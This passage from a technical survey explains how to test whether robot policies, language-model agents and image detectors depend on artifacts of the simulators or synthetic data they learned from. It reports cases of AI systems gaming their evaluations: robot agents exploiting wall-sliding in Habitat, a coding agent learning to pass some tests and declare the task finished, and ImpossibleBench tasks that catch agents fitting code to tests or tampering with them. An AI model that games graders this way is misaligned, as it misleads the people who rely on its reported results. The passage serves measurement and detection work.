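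Varying the limit avoids having to choose a single one. In *MiniFool*, Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025) measured each change in units of the measurement uncertainty, then scaled that uncertainty up and down to see when a network's answer changed. They tested a network that had classified seven real signals from IceCube, a detector buried in the Antarctic ice, as tau neutrinos. With a realistic uncertainty of 10% in each reading, only one of the seven classifications changed. The other six changed only when the assumed uncertainty was about ten times larger, which measurements of the detector rule out.

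In simulations, signals that the network had misclassified typically changed classification at or below the realistic uncertainty, while correctly classified ones changed only well above it. The one fragile signal may therefore be a mistake. The original analysis had expected an average of 0.5 false signals, which implies about a 39% chance of at least one.

A high rate is most useful for suggesting what to investigate next. The tester can see which inputs the search changed most, think of a physical cause, and then change that cause alone by a realistic amount. If real data with known answers exist, the tester can also compare the predicted effect with the actual error. The ATLAS Collaboration made this comparison for a network that used 15 summary features of each jet. By making changes one at a time, it had derived a maximum for how much the share of top-quark jets the network recognised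 would differ between simulated and real data. The measured difference was within that maximum at every momentum tested.

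## Robots trained and tested in simulation

A robot's policy affects its own data, because the actions it chooses determine what the robot encounters next, whereas the networks in the physics examples had no effect on the jets they classified. If a fault in the simulator raises the score, training makes the simulated robot trigger the fault more and more often. The hide-and-seek agents learned to surf on boxes this way.

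To test for domain shift, a tester must compare simulated and real data on the states that the trained policy reaches, and repeat the comparison after any further training, because training can change how often the robot reaches states that the simulator models badly. Suppose a simulator is accurate except when the robot touches a wall. A robot that moves at random touches a wall in 2% of its steps, so the simulator is accurate 98% of the time. Training then teaches the robot a shortcut along the walls, and it touches one in 40% of its steps. The same simulator is now accurate only 60% of the time.

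Small simulator errors also grow over time. Once a real robot stops at a wall that the simulated robot slid past, everything it sees afterwards is different. To find where the two runs diverge, the tester can record the policy's actions on the real robot and replay them in the simulator from the same starting position. *SceneRig* (2026) describes such a replay with 25 recordings of people steering a real robot. Those recordings cover only the states that people reached, so a tester checking a trained policy should record that policy instead.

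### The agents that slid along walls

Kadian and colleagues tested whether scores in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors, predict scores on a real robot. The robot had to drive to a given point and stop within 20 centimetres of it. The researchers arranged cardboard obstacles in a room in three layouts, scanned each layout in 3D, and loaded the scans into Habitat. They ran nine navigation agents on the same 15 routes, three times each, in the simulator and in the room. All nine had trained in other simulated buildings for 500 million steps.

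The researchers first used the settings of a 2019 Habitat competition. All but one of the agents succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. For a second score, SPL, which gives less credit for longer routes, the correlation was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of agents ranked in the wrong order in simulation.

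One cause was how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that drove into a wall slid along it, but the real robot's bump sensors made it stop. Many simulators allow sliding because it makes movement smooth for human users. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even if the line passed through a wall, so an agent could get a better score than the best possible route would give.

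Kadian and colleagues then searched for the settings that gave the highest correlation. They tried sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, sliding off with no movement error, raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL and reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs to five. The competition had also used no movement error, so disabling sliding accounts for the whole improvement.

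The true correlation may be lower than 0.844, because the researchers chose the settings that worked best for these nine agents. Even without that problem, the 95% confidence interval with only nine agents would be roughly 0.4 to 0.97.

Their results also show that a fall in score is weak evidence of a learned exploit. In a larger set of scanned buildings, disabling sliding cut the average SPL from 0.61 to 0.34 for the three agents trained with sliding. It also cut the average from 0.63 to 0.46 for the six agents trained without it, because sliding helps any agent that bumps into walls. The larger fall suggests that the first three had learned to use sliding, but they had also trained without movement errors, which could have made them less robust. In Kadian and colleagues' test room, the three agents trained with sliding averaged an SPL of 0.61 on a real robot, compared with 0.55 for the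 other six, although the paper says that policies that exploit sliding fail disastrously on real robots.

### Measuring how well a simulator predicts

The correlation that Kadian and colleagues used is Pearson's r, calculated across policies. If policy i scores sᵢ in simulation and yᵢ in reality, and s̄ and ȳ are the averages, then:

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. A simulator that scores every policy 20 points too high still has a correlation of 1.

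Researchers now often report a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, define it as:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ| × vᵢⱼ

Here vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula finds the largest real difference between it and any policy the simulator misorders with it, then averages these differences over all N policies.

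Suppose three policies succeed 60%, 50% and 20% of the time in reality, and 80%, 85% and 40% in simulation. The correlation is 0.94, but the simulation ranks the first two policies in the wrong order. Their success rates differ by 10 points in reality, so the MMRV is (10 + 10 + 0)/3 = 6.7 points.

### Predictions in 2025 and 2026

Many current robots run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers increasingly test these models in simulated reconstructions of real scenes. With PolaRiS, a user films a scene for a few minutes, and software turns the video into a 3D model made of small coloured discs. A physics engine calculates the contacts between objects. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a panoramic photograph instead. *DREAM* (2026) also tests policies in a reconstruction of the robot's scene.

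A learned video simulator replaces the physics engine with a neural network that predicts the next camera image from the robot's actions. *RoboWorld* (2026) compares scores from one such simulator with those on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real trials. *BWM* (2026) compares six video simulators, but checks them against RoboTwin, a conventional simulator, not real robots. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three conventional simulators with the same real robot setup.

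| Source | What it compares | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Vision-language-action models on six tasks | 0.9 on average, 0.81 on the worst task |
| Lu and colleagues | Four policies, with familiar and new scenes and objects | 0.91 |
| *DREAM* | Three types of policy on two tasks | 0.98 and 0.99 |
| *A Practical Recipe* | Five policies in SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM | 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79 on average |
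| *RoboWorld* | Eight policies | 0.989, or 0.944 with a different AI judge |
| *BWM* | Five policies in six video simulators, against RoboTwin | 0.483 to 0.986 |

Some of these figures are based on very few policies, and a random guess would put three policies in the right order one time in six. The correlation also depends on what the test varies. For VLA-Arena, it was 0.99 when the researchers reworded the instructions but 0.24 when they changed lighting and other visual conditions.

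The video simulator Ctrl-World had the highest correlation in *BWM*, at 0.986, but Jain and colleagues found that it often hallucinated when the robot touched objects and clearly misranked their policies, with an MMRV of 0.22. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) report strong correlations for their own video simulator in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*. However, they drew the starting positions from its training distribution, where it should be most accurate, and its scores still tended to be slightly too high on three of four tasks.

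A rebuilt scene can look real to a person and still cause a policy to make mistakes. The policies in PolaRiS had been trained on real images, and at first their scores in the rebuilt scenes correlated too weakly with their real scores to rank them. To fix this, Jain and colleagues trained each policy briefly on about 350 demonstrations from other simulated scenes. This raised the correlation, but training for too long lowered it again. *A Practical Recipe* describes a similar pattern, in which training on ten simulated demonstrations per task gave the best agreement with the real robot. Training on 20 made the simulator a less accurate guide to which changes harmed the policies most than training on none, perhaps because the policies had overfitted to the simulator's artifacts.

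### Policies optimised inside the simulator

Many of the policies in the table learned mainly from real robots, so they had little chance to learn a simulator's faults. A policy optimised inside the simulator can learn them. The simulated and real scores of eight policies can therefore lie on a straight line while those of a ninth, trained to maximise the simulated score, lie far from it. Kadian and colleagues trained all their agents in simulation, and the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18 until they disabled sliding.

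Choosing the policy with the highest score also inflates that score, even if none of the policies has learned an exploit. *Agentic Intelligence for the Physical World* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a calculation in which the best of 27 evaluations, each of 100 episodes, scored 9.8 points too high on average. Testing the winner again with new random seeds removes this error, but an exploit would still inflate the score because the fault is still in the simulator.

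Learned simulators also have faults. In one test from *MiraBench* (2026), the instruction describes a robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton. The video model showed a clean lift, probably because most of its training examples were successes. Training in such a simulator could reward a policy for a bad grasp. *DexWAC* (2026) reports that a video simulator adapted with only 50 recordings per task could not cover every kind of contact. As training continued, the policy could start to favour outcomes that scored well but were physically impossible. The problem was worst when the system generated several possible actions and chose the one with the highest predicted score, because this favours actions whose predicted scores are too high.

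Training in an imperfect simulator can still help. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from a video model raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compares two video simulators, WorldSync and Ctrl-World, by using each to improve the same policy. On a real box-packing task, training with WorldSync raised success from 40% to 60%, while training with Ctrl-World left it at 40%. Each rate comes from only 25 trials, so this difference could be due to chance, but WorldSync finished 12 to 24 percentage points ahead on all four real tasks. Ctrl-World's correlation of 0.986 in *BWM* therefore did not guarantee that it would be good for training, although the tasks and training data differed.

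A high correlation between simulated and real-world performance is good evidence that the simulator can be used to choose between policies similar to those already tested, but a new policy optimised in the simulator still needs its own real-world trials.

### Correcting simulated scores with a few real trials

Real trials are slow, but a few of them can correct a large number of simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their method SureSim. The tester picks some situations at random, runs the policy in each of them both in reality and in simulation, and runs many more situations in simulation alone. One version of the estimate is:

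corrected score = average simulated score in the extra runs + average of (real − simulated) in the pairs

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 40 paired situations, it succeeds 78% of the time in simulation and 60% in reality. Correcting for the simulator's 18-point overestimate gives 80% + (60% − 78%) = 62%. The result is slightly above 60% because the 40 situations were slightly harder than average in simulation.

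The 40 real trials alone would give a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/40), or 7.7 points. The standard error of the corrected estimate is:

√(D²/40 + 0.8 × 0.2/1,000)

D is the standard deviation of the difference between the real and simulated scores in each pair. If D is 0.35, the standard error is 5.7 points. Matching that with real trials alone would take about 75. Even unlimited simulated runs would reduce the standard error only to 5.5 points, because the first term depends on the 40 pairs.

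Simulated runs add no precision if D is at least as large as the standard deviation of the real scores, which is 0.49 here. In general, they help only if:

ρ > σₛ / (2σᵧ)

The standard deviations of the simulated and real scores are σₛ and σᵧ, and ρ is the correlation between the two scores across situations. If both scores vary equally, ρ must be above 0.5. This correlation measures whether a single policy succeeds in the same situations in simulation as in reality, so a simulator could rank policies perfectly and still have a ρ near zero.

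A simulator can match a policy's overall success rate without matching its individual outcomes. In *SceneRig*, one policy succeeded in 33 of 50 real episodes and in 33 of the 50 reconstructions, but the outcomes matched in only 36 episodes. The differences between real and simulated outcomes have a variance of 14/50 = 0.28, compared with 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.22 for the real outcomes alone, so using these simulated runs to correct the estimate of the real success rate would make it less precise. Averaging several simulated runs of each situation reduces this problem. Badithela and colleagues averaged 20 simulated runs, with slightly different starting positions, for each real run.

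The SureSim experiments used a robot arm that moved toy kitchen items, with 60 pairs in each experiment. One policy was a diffusion policy trained only to move a tomato, and the other was π0, a general-purpose model fine-tuned on seven objects.

| Experiment | ρ | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
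| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the last experiment, π0 had an average real score of 98%, so there was almost no variation for the simulator to predict.

The correction is valid only if the paired situations and the extra simulated situations come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues took most of their extra objects from a separate digital collection. In the experiment with four starting positions, π0 scored 77% in simulation on the extra objects and 82% on the paired ones, so the two sets may not have been equally hard. The correction also applies to only one policy. Further training in the simulator may widen that policy's 18-point gap, so the tester must measure it again afterward.

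### Which of the physicists' tests work for robots

Most of the physicists' tests can be adapted to robots, but the ones that use real data need robot time.

| Test | Version for a robot policy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on transitions | Flag any step in which a robot hits a wall and keeps moving | Computing time |
| Intervention | Turn sliding off and run the same policy again | Under a minute for Kadian and colleagues' nine agents |
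| Cross-simulator test | Run the policy in a scene rebuilt by another method | Under an hour per scene with PolaRiS, plus the runs |
| Comparison with real data | Replay the policy's recorded actions in the simulator | Robot time to record them |
| Measuring real error | Run paired trials | About six minutes per real trial for Kadian and colleagues |

Tests of a posterior's calibration do not carry over directly, because a policy outputs actions and not a distribution over parameters.

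The cross-simulator test is harder to interpret here than in physics. It requires frozen weights, but the policies in PolaRiS needed some training on simulated images before their scores were meaningful. A frozen policy may therefore fail in a second simulator only because the images look unfamiliar. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) compares two reconstructions of one robot's workspace, using two policies on five tasks each. The average gap between simulated and real scores was 17.5 points with a default reconstruction and 7.0 with a more careful one. The two reconstructions differed in object shapes, physical settings and background, so the comparison does not show which of these changes reduced the gap.

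Jain and colleagues separated the effects of appearance from those of physics by giving simulated images to a policy that controlled a real robot. They concluded that most of the error came from the images. This method isolates one component directly, but it takes as much robot time as an ordinary real trial.

Real trials still take the most resources. Kadian and colleagues' 405 real trials took 40.5 hours, or five working days, with a person watching for safety. *A Practical Recipe* used 1,115 real trials alongside 11,800 simulated ones, but this allowed only five real trials for each combination of policy, task and type of change.

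## Language-model agents trained in synthetic environments

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a command or a request to a booking tool, and reads text in return. Its simulator therefore doesn't need cameras or a physics engine, and another language model can write most of it. Developers use these simulators because reinforcement learning repeats each task many times, which would be slow and expensive on real services.

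### The parts of a synthetic environment

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe a pipeline called Agent World Model, which generated 1,000 environments in four steps:

1. A language model invents a scenario, such as an online shop, and ten tasks that a user might want done there.
2. It designs a database to support those tasks and fills it with sample records.
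3. It writes the tools, which are Python functions that read and change the database. An average environment has 35 of them.
4. For each task, it writes a check that compares the database before and after the agent's attempt. A second model, acting as judge, reads the result of the check and a record of the attempt, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

This order of work creates an artifact. The model adds only the tables and tools that some task requires, and it chooses sample records that make every task possible. An agent could therefore learn that every request can be met, which is not true in real shops. The pipeline also leaves out logging in and clicking through pages.

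*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model in place of the environment's code and database. The model reads each tool request and writes a plausible reply. It might reply differently to the same request on another attempt, so its prompt includes a list of earlier requests and replies for that task. This makes the replies consistent but not necessarily correct. For example, a simulated server might restart without trouble when a real one would not.

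A language model also plays the user. The researchers remove important facts from each instruction, such as that someone has just installed a new version of the software, and the simulated user reveals them if the agent asks. The reward is:

reward = F × (S + Q)/2

F is 0 if the agent does something forbidden and 1 otherwise, S is the share of the required steps it completes, and Q is the share of the required questions it asks. Since every instruction leaves something out, an agent could learn to ask questions even when people have already given all the details.

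Graders also introduce artifacts. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of TMax, a collection of about 15,000 tasks for agents that type commands into a computer. More than 60% of the tasks had at least one fault, such as a check too weak to catch wrong solutions. The audit did not run the tasks, so some of these faults may be false alarms. Training on fewer than 30% of the tasks nevertheless improved agents more than training on all of them, by 106% on one benchmark and 30% on another. The smaller set also excluded tasks that a strong model failed twice, so better graders may not explain the whole improvement.

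Yao and colleagues trained an agent on a different collection, giving half the reward for the share of tests passed and half for passing them all. The agent's scores rose on tasks like those in training but fell on other benchmarks. It had learned to pass some of the tests and then declare the task finished. Starting from a model trained on more varied demonstrations prevented the decline, perhaps because that model could solve more of the tasks properly.

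### Training in one environment and testing in others

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents separately in five text environments and tested each agent in all five. WebShop is a simulated online shop, SearchQA is a set of questions to answer with a search engine, TextCraft is a crafting game based on Minecraft, AlfWorld is a simulated house, and BabyAI is a grid world. The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table shows how many points the larger model gained or lost, averaged over eight attempts per task.

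| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| AlfWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

Agents gained an average of 41 points in the environment they trained in and 3.4 points elsewhere. This gap is weak evidence of reliance on artifacts, because much of what an agent learns is useful only for one kind of task. Knowing how to search a house, for example, doesn't help with shopping. Skills did transfer between similar tasks. The agent trained in SearchQA learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request, and searching this way also works for shopping.

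The largest loss was in WebShop, where training in BabyAI lowered the score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list. The loss does not seem to be a fluke of one training run, because the TextCraft agent's WebShop score also fell, from 38.3 to 23.0, when they trained it further in BabyAI. But the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after it trained in BabyAI with the same lists. The lists therefore can't be the whole explanation, and only an experiment that removes them could show whether they contribute.

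### Keeping the task and changing the harness

Moving an agent to another environment changes the task, the knowledge required and the interface at once. A narrower test keeps the task and changes the harness, which is the software around a language model that supplies its system prompt, tools and tool results. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists three habits that an agent can pick up from a single harness. The agent may write its actions in only one format, depend on the order in which the harness presents earlier steps, or wait for the harness to prompt it to reflect or stop.

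In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) divided a harness into five components: the system prompt, the tools, the feedback from the environment, the handling of earlier conversation, and the workflow. They wrote three versions of each, giving 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. They trained one agent on a single harness and another on 18, chosen so that every pair of versions from different components appeared equally often. They tested both agents on 18 new combinations and on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The table gives the scores of a 30-billion-parameter model on tasks that involve files in a workspace.

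| | Original harness | 18 new combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original harness | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| Trained on 18 harnesses | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

The two agents performed equally well on the original harness, so a difference in general skill is unlikely to explain the 10.5-point gap on the new combinations. However, the second agent had already encountered every component version in those combinations, though never in the same arrangement. On Claude Code, which was new to both agents, the gap was 3.6 points. This smaller gap better indicates how much varied training helps on an unfamiliar harness.

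The harness also affects how hard the task is. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested six versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on 500 software problems. On average, the versions solved 2.1% with the harness Aider and 9.3% with OpenHands. Reinforcement learning on four harnesses raised scores on those four by an estimated 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points. It produced no measurable gain on a fifth, although a modest gain would be hard to detect with scores this low. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) moved an office assistant to a new, stronger harness called ZeroClaw, and the share of tasks it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 59.6% to 73.9%.

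A tester should therefore compare different agents on the same harness, as in a cross-simulator test. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) includes such a comparison of two agents trained on the same tasks.

| | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| Trained on ZeroClaw | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| Trained on all three harnesses | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

The agent trained on all three harnesses (last row) scored 15.7 points higher on Codex than the agent trained on ZeroClaw alone, which suggests that the low scores on Codex were not just due to the tasks being too hard for the model there. The ZeroClaw agent may have relied on features of its own harness, or it may never have learned to use Codex's tools.

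Training on several harnesses does not entirely remove an agent's dependence on its harness. Agents trained with the method in *Harness-S* (2026) still outperformed other agents on Claude Code and OpenClaw, but scored lower there than on their original harness.

### Adding irrelevant text to what the agent sees

If agents learn to rely on incidental patterns in their observations, adding irrelevant text during training might make those patterns less useful. Liu, Guan and colleagues tested this in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. In half of the training episodes, they added details unrelated to the goal, such as the colour of a wall, but kept the goals, available actions and rewards the same.

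They used WebShop, AlfWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the simulated laboratory SciWorld. They started with two versions of the model, one with a little reinforcement learning in WebShop and one that had also learned from demonstrations. The table shows the agent's average success rate in environments other than the one it had just been trained in, calculated from the rates in the paper. It includes SciWorld only for the second version.

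| Starting model | Trained in | Before training | Ordinary training | With irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without demonstrations | AlfWorld | 23.5% | 14.6% | 17.5% |
| Without demonstrations | WebShop | 19.2% | 11.8% | 14.4% |
| Without demonstrations | Sokoban | 30.1% | 17.8% | 23.0% |
| With demonstrations | AlfWorld | 23.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% |
| With demonstrations | WebShop | 18.0% | 13.3% | 17.7% |
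| With demonstrations | Sokoban | 26.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

The irrelevant text reduced the damage from training in all six comparisons, but every agent still did worse in the other environments than it had before training. For the model without demonstrations, the paper gives relative improvements of 33%, 36% and 43%, but its success rates imply only 20%, 22% and 30%.

One of the paper's examples adds a random WebShop page to an AlfWorld observation. An agent trained that way and then tested in WebShop would already have seen text from the test environment, so adding neutral text instead makes a cleaner experiment.

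Liu and colleagues describe their results as causal evidence that richer observations make agents more robust. The experiment supports a causal effect of the added text on transfer, but it does not show which patterns the ordinary agents relied on, because it compares agents with different training. To test whether a particular agent relies on a pattern, a tester would freeze the agent, add or remove text in its own environment, and see whether its actions change.

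### Replacing simulated users with people

The most direct way to test a simulated user is to replace it with a person. Each person receives the same goal and private facts, and the agent's weights, the tools and the grader stay the same. The tester should also run the model from before training, because people may be harder to help than a simulated user regardless of what the agent has learned.

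Suppose training raises an agent's success rate from 40% to 70% with simulated users, but only from 35% to 45% with people. The untrained agent does 5 points worse with people because they make the task harder. The trained agent does 25 points worse, so the additional 20 points reflect something it learned that works only with the simulated users. For example, it might have learned to expect an immediate and complete answer to every question.

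Once such a gap appears, the tester can change one trait of the simulated user at a time. For example, the tester can make the user forget an order number in some conversations, but otherwise speak as before, to see whether the agent depends on complete answers. Because sessions with people are slow, the tester can also run just a few and use them to correct the results of a larger number of simulated sessions, as Badithela and colleagues did with robots.

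Testing agents on another benchmark is not always a substitute for testing them with people. Lyu and colleagues tested their agents on TAU-2, in which agents serve customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A language model plays those customers too, so a good score could still depend on habits that simulated users share.

### Tasks whose tests contradict the instructions

A coding agent can pass its tests by solving the stated problem or by fitting its code to the tests. A tester can distinguish the two by making the tests contradict the instructions. Suppose the instructions require a function to round 2.5 up to 3, but the test passes only if the function returns 2. No program can satisfy both, so an agent that passes must have followed the test or tampered with it. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark, consists of coding tasks with such conflicts.

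The pass rate measures how often the agent puts the grader ahead of the instructions, but a pass doesn't always indicate bad intent. A programmer who finds such a conflict might reasonably assume that the instructions contain a mistake. The tester should therefore tell the agent that the instructions take priority and to report any conflict. Reading the code also helps, because it shows whether the agent changed the rounding rule or deleted the test.

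Exploiting a grader is different from depending on an incidental cue. If an agent writes its program to match the test, changing the test's expected answer from 2 to 4 should make the program return 4. An agent that depends on BabyAI's lists of valid actions would fail without them, even if the grader stayed the same.

Contradictory tasks would miss some habits that agents learn from faulty graders. The agent that stopped early in Yao and colleagues' experiment could fail every contradictory task and still leave ordinary work half-finished. An agent can keep such a habit even under a perfect grader, because it learned the habit during training and can repeat it without seeing the grader.

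### Evidence that synthetic training transfers well

Wang, Xu and colleagues trained agents only in Agent World Model's environments, which they had not designed for any particular benchmark. They report that the agents generalised well to three tool-use benchmarks. This is plausible, because relying on a quirk of one simulated shop earns an agent little reward in the other 999 environments, and a database keeps the results of its actions consistent. Lyu and colleagues report that models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, trained on their synthetic tasks, beat a 32-billion-parameter model on several agent benchmarks.

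Training on a narrow set of tasks can even improve performance on other tasks. Yao and colleagues trained an agent only on debugging and system administration, then tested it on eight kinds of command-line task. Its overall success rate rose from 32.3% to 49.2%, compared with 53.9% for an agent trained on all eight kinds. Its success rate on data processing, which it hadn't trained on, rose from 29.2% to 47.7%.

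These results are strong evidence that agents learn a good deal more than the quirks of their simulator. But an agent that relies on an artifact can still score higher on a benchmark after training if its new skills raise the score by more than that reliance lowers it. Training in varied environments also doesn't protect against artifacts that all of them share. Yao and colleagues' test tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks, and all 1,000 of Agent World Model's environments come from a process that tries to make every task possible. To check whether an agent relies on every task being possible, a tester could add requests that the tools cannot fulfil and count how often the agent says so, before and after training.

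### Telling a learned artifact from a lack of skill

When an agent fails in a new environment, it may have relied on an artifact of the old one, or it may lack a skill that the new one requires. The types of failure can help show which. A rise in commands that the harness cannot parse suggests that the agent is still using the format it learned in the old environment. Xi and colleagues used a language model to sort failures into eight types. In WebShop, errors in keeping track of earlier information made up 4.3% of failures for the agent trained there and 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. This difference looks more like a lack of practice with long pages than reliance on an artifact, but it could be either.

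A better test stays in the original environment, where the agent has already shown that it can do the task. For the BabyAI lists, it could work as follows:

1. Run the agent and the model from before training on the same tasks, and keep the tasks that both usually solve. This matches the difficulty for the two models.
2. Run both again on those tasks with the lists in place. Some of the earlier successes were luck, so the scores will probably fall slightly, and these new scores are the baseline.
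3. Remove the lists, keep everything else the same, and compare how far each score falls.

Suppose both models score 90% with the lists. If both fall to 80% without them, the lists are simply useful. If the original model falls to 80% but the trained agent falls to 45%, training has made the agent more dependent on the lists. The tester can then add similar lists to WebShop and see whether the trained agent's score recovers there.

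A test that changes the environment must preserve the information the agent needs for the task. Renaming a tool from "delete_file" to "remove_file" tests whether the agent depends on the exact name. Renaming it "tool_7" also hides what the tool does, so an agent might fail even if it doesn't depend on the original name. Bai and colleagues used both related and meaningless names, and the related names make the fairer test.

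Commercial harnesses are often unsuitable for this work because, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), their parts are too closely connected to vary one mechanism alone. *MiMo-V2.6* describes small harnesses with interchangeable parts as an alternative. Among Bai and colleagues' 243 harnesses, ten differ from the original in exactly one component. Running the single-harness agent on those ten would show which components it depends on.

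### Physicists' tests for language agents

Changing one property at a time is easier here than in physics or robotics. The tester can save the database and conversation, edit one line of text, and continue from the same point. But an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If a change lowers the success rate from 60% to 50%, then with 100 independent attempts in each condition the standard error of the difference is 7 points, so the tester could easily miss the effect. With 800 attempts in each, the standard error is 2.5 points.

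Cross-simulator tests also work for language-model agents, because a language model can read the instructions for a new harness and use it without retraining. Transition checks work well when code runs the environment, since a program can inspect the database after every action. When a language model simulates the tools, the tester can at least repeat a request that should change nothing and see whether the reply stays the same.

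Two-sample tests need records of real use, but Yao and colleagues note that public records of real users working with agents are scarce. A company with its own records could compare them with synthetic conversations. The searches for harmful perturbations can be adapted to text, but text has no measurement uncertainty that could be used to judge which changes are realistic.

The tests of a posterior have no direct counterpart for language-model agents, just as they have none for robots. There is also no equivalent of increasing the resolution. A physicist can use smaller time steps and expect the result to approach the solution of known equations, but no setting of a simulated customer makes its behavior approach that of a real one.

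## Generated training data and labels computed by a simulator

Developers also use generative models to produce fixed datasets for training image detectors, safety classifiers or other language models. The generator is then the simulator, and it leaves traces in its output. An image generator may always make pictures of 512 by 512 pixels. A language model may repeat certain phrases, write answers of similar length, or pick some numbers more often than others when asked for random ones. The software that stores the output can leave traces too, such as a file format or a template.

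A classifier can use a trace of how the data was generated only if that trace is more common with one label than with another. For example, style reveals the label if a language model writes the harmful examples and people write the harmless ones, but not if the same model writes both in one style.

### Detectors of AI-generated images

A detector of AI-generated images is supposed to find traces of the generator, such as the faint grid-like pattern that some older generators leave in every image. File format is not such a trace, because anyone can save any picture as a JPEG. A detector that relies on the format will fail when people share generated images as JPEGs.

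Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues found this problem in GenImage, a large public dataset, in *Fake or JPEG?* (2024). Its real photographs were JPEGs of many sizes, while its generated images were lossless PNGs with one fixed size per generator. When they compressed the generated test images, the detectors classified many of them as real. This was weak evidence that the detectors relied on file format, because compression might also destroy the traces that detectors should use.

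They therefore compressed real photographs, which contain no such traces. Compression alone pushed one detector's answers towards "real". It classified 80.45% of the photographs as real when they were uncompressed, 94.84% after light compression and 100% after heavier compression. The detectors also tended to do worse on real photographs that were close in size to the generated images they had trained on.

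The researchers then trained new detectors on real and generated images of similar size and the same JPEG quality. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy across GenImage's eight generators rose.

| Training data | ResNet50 detector | Swin-T detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.68% | 74.09% |
| Matched in size and compression | 82.74% | 85.83% |

Detectors trained on images from Stable Diffusion were about 7 points less accurate when tested on images from Wukong. Both generators make 512 by 512 images, so the original detectors had probably been relying on image size. According to *Where Detectors Fail* (2026), compressing GenImage's generated images before testing is now standard practice.

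### Separating bias from lost evidence

Accuracy can fall after compression because a detector treats compression as a sign of one class, or because the evidence it needs is gone. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, separate these explanations by looking at the detector's scores. A detector C gives each image x a score from 0 (real) to 1 (generated). If T is a change such as compression, the score shift is:

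Δ(x) = C(T(x)) − C(x)

The tester averages the shift in the detector's score separately over real and generated images. If compression only hides evidence, the scores of real images rise towards 0.5 and those of generated images fall towards it, so the two averages roughly cancel. If the detector treats compression as a sign of one class, both averages have the same sign. To compute the combined measure, the tester adds the two averages at each level of compression, takes the absolute value of the sum, and averages over levels. The result ranges from 0 to 2.

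Ricker and colleagues checked the method on three detectors that they had trained on 800 real and 800 generated images each.

| Compression in training | Shift for real images | Shift for generated images | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, in both classes | +0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Real images only | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Generated images only | +0.624 | +0.252 | 0.876 |

The combined measure can mislead when a detector is more confident about one class. Suppose real images score 0.05 on average and generated ones 0.75, and compression destroys all the evidence, moving both to 0.5. The shifts of +0.45 and −0.25 give a combined value of 0.20, even though there is no bias. Two shifts in the same direction, as in the last two rows, are much clearer evidence of bias.

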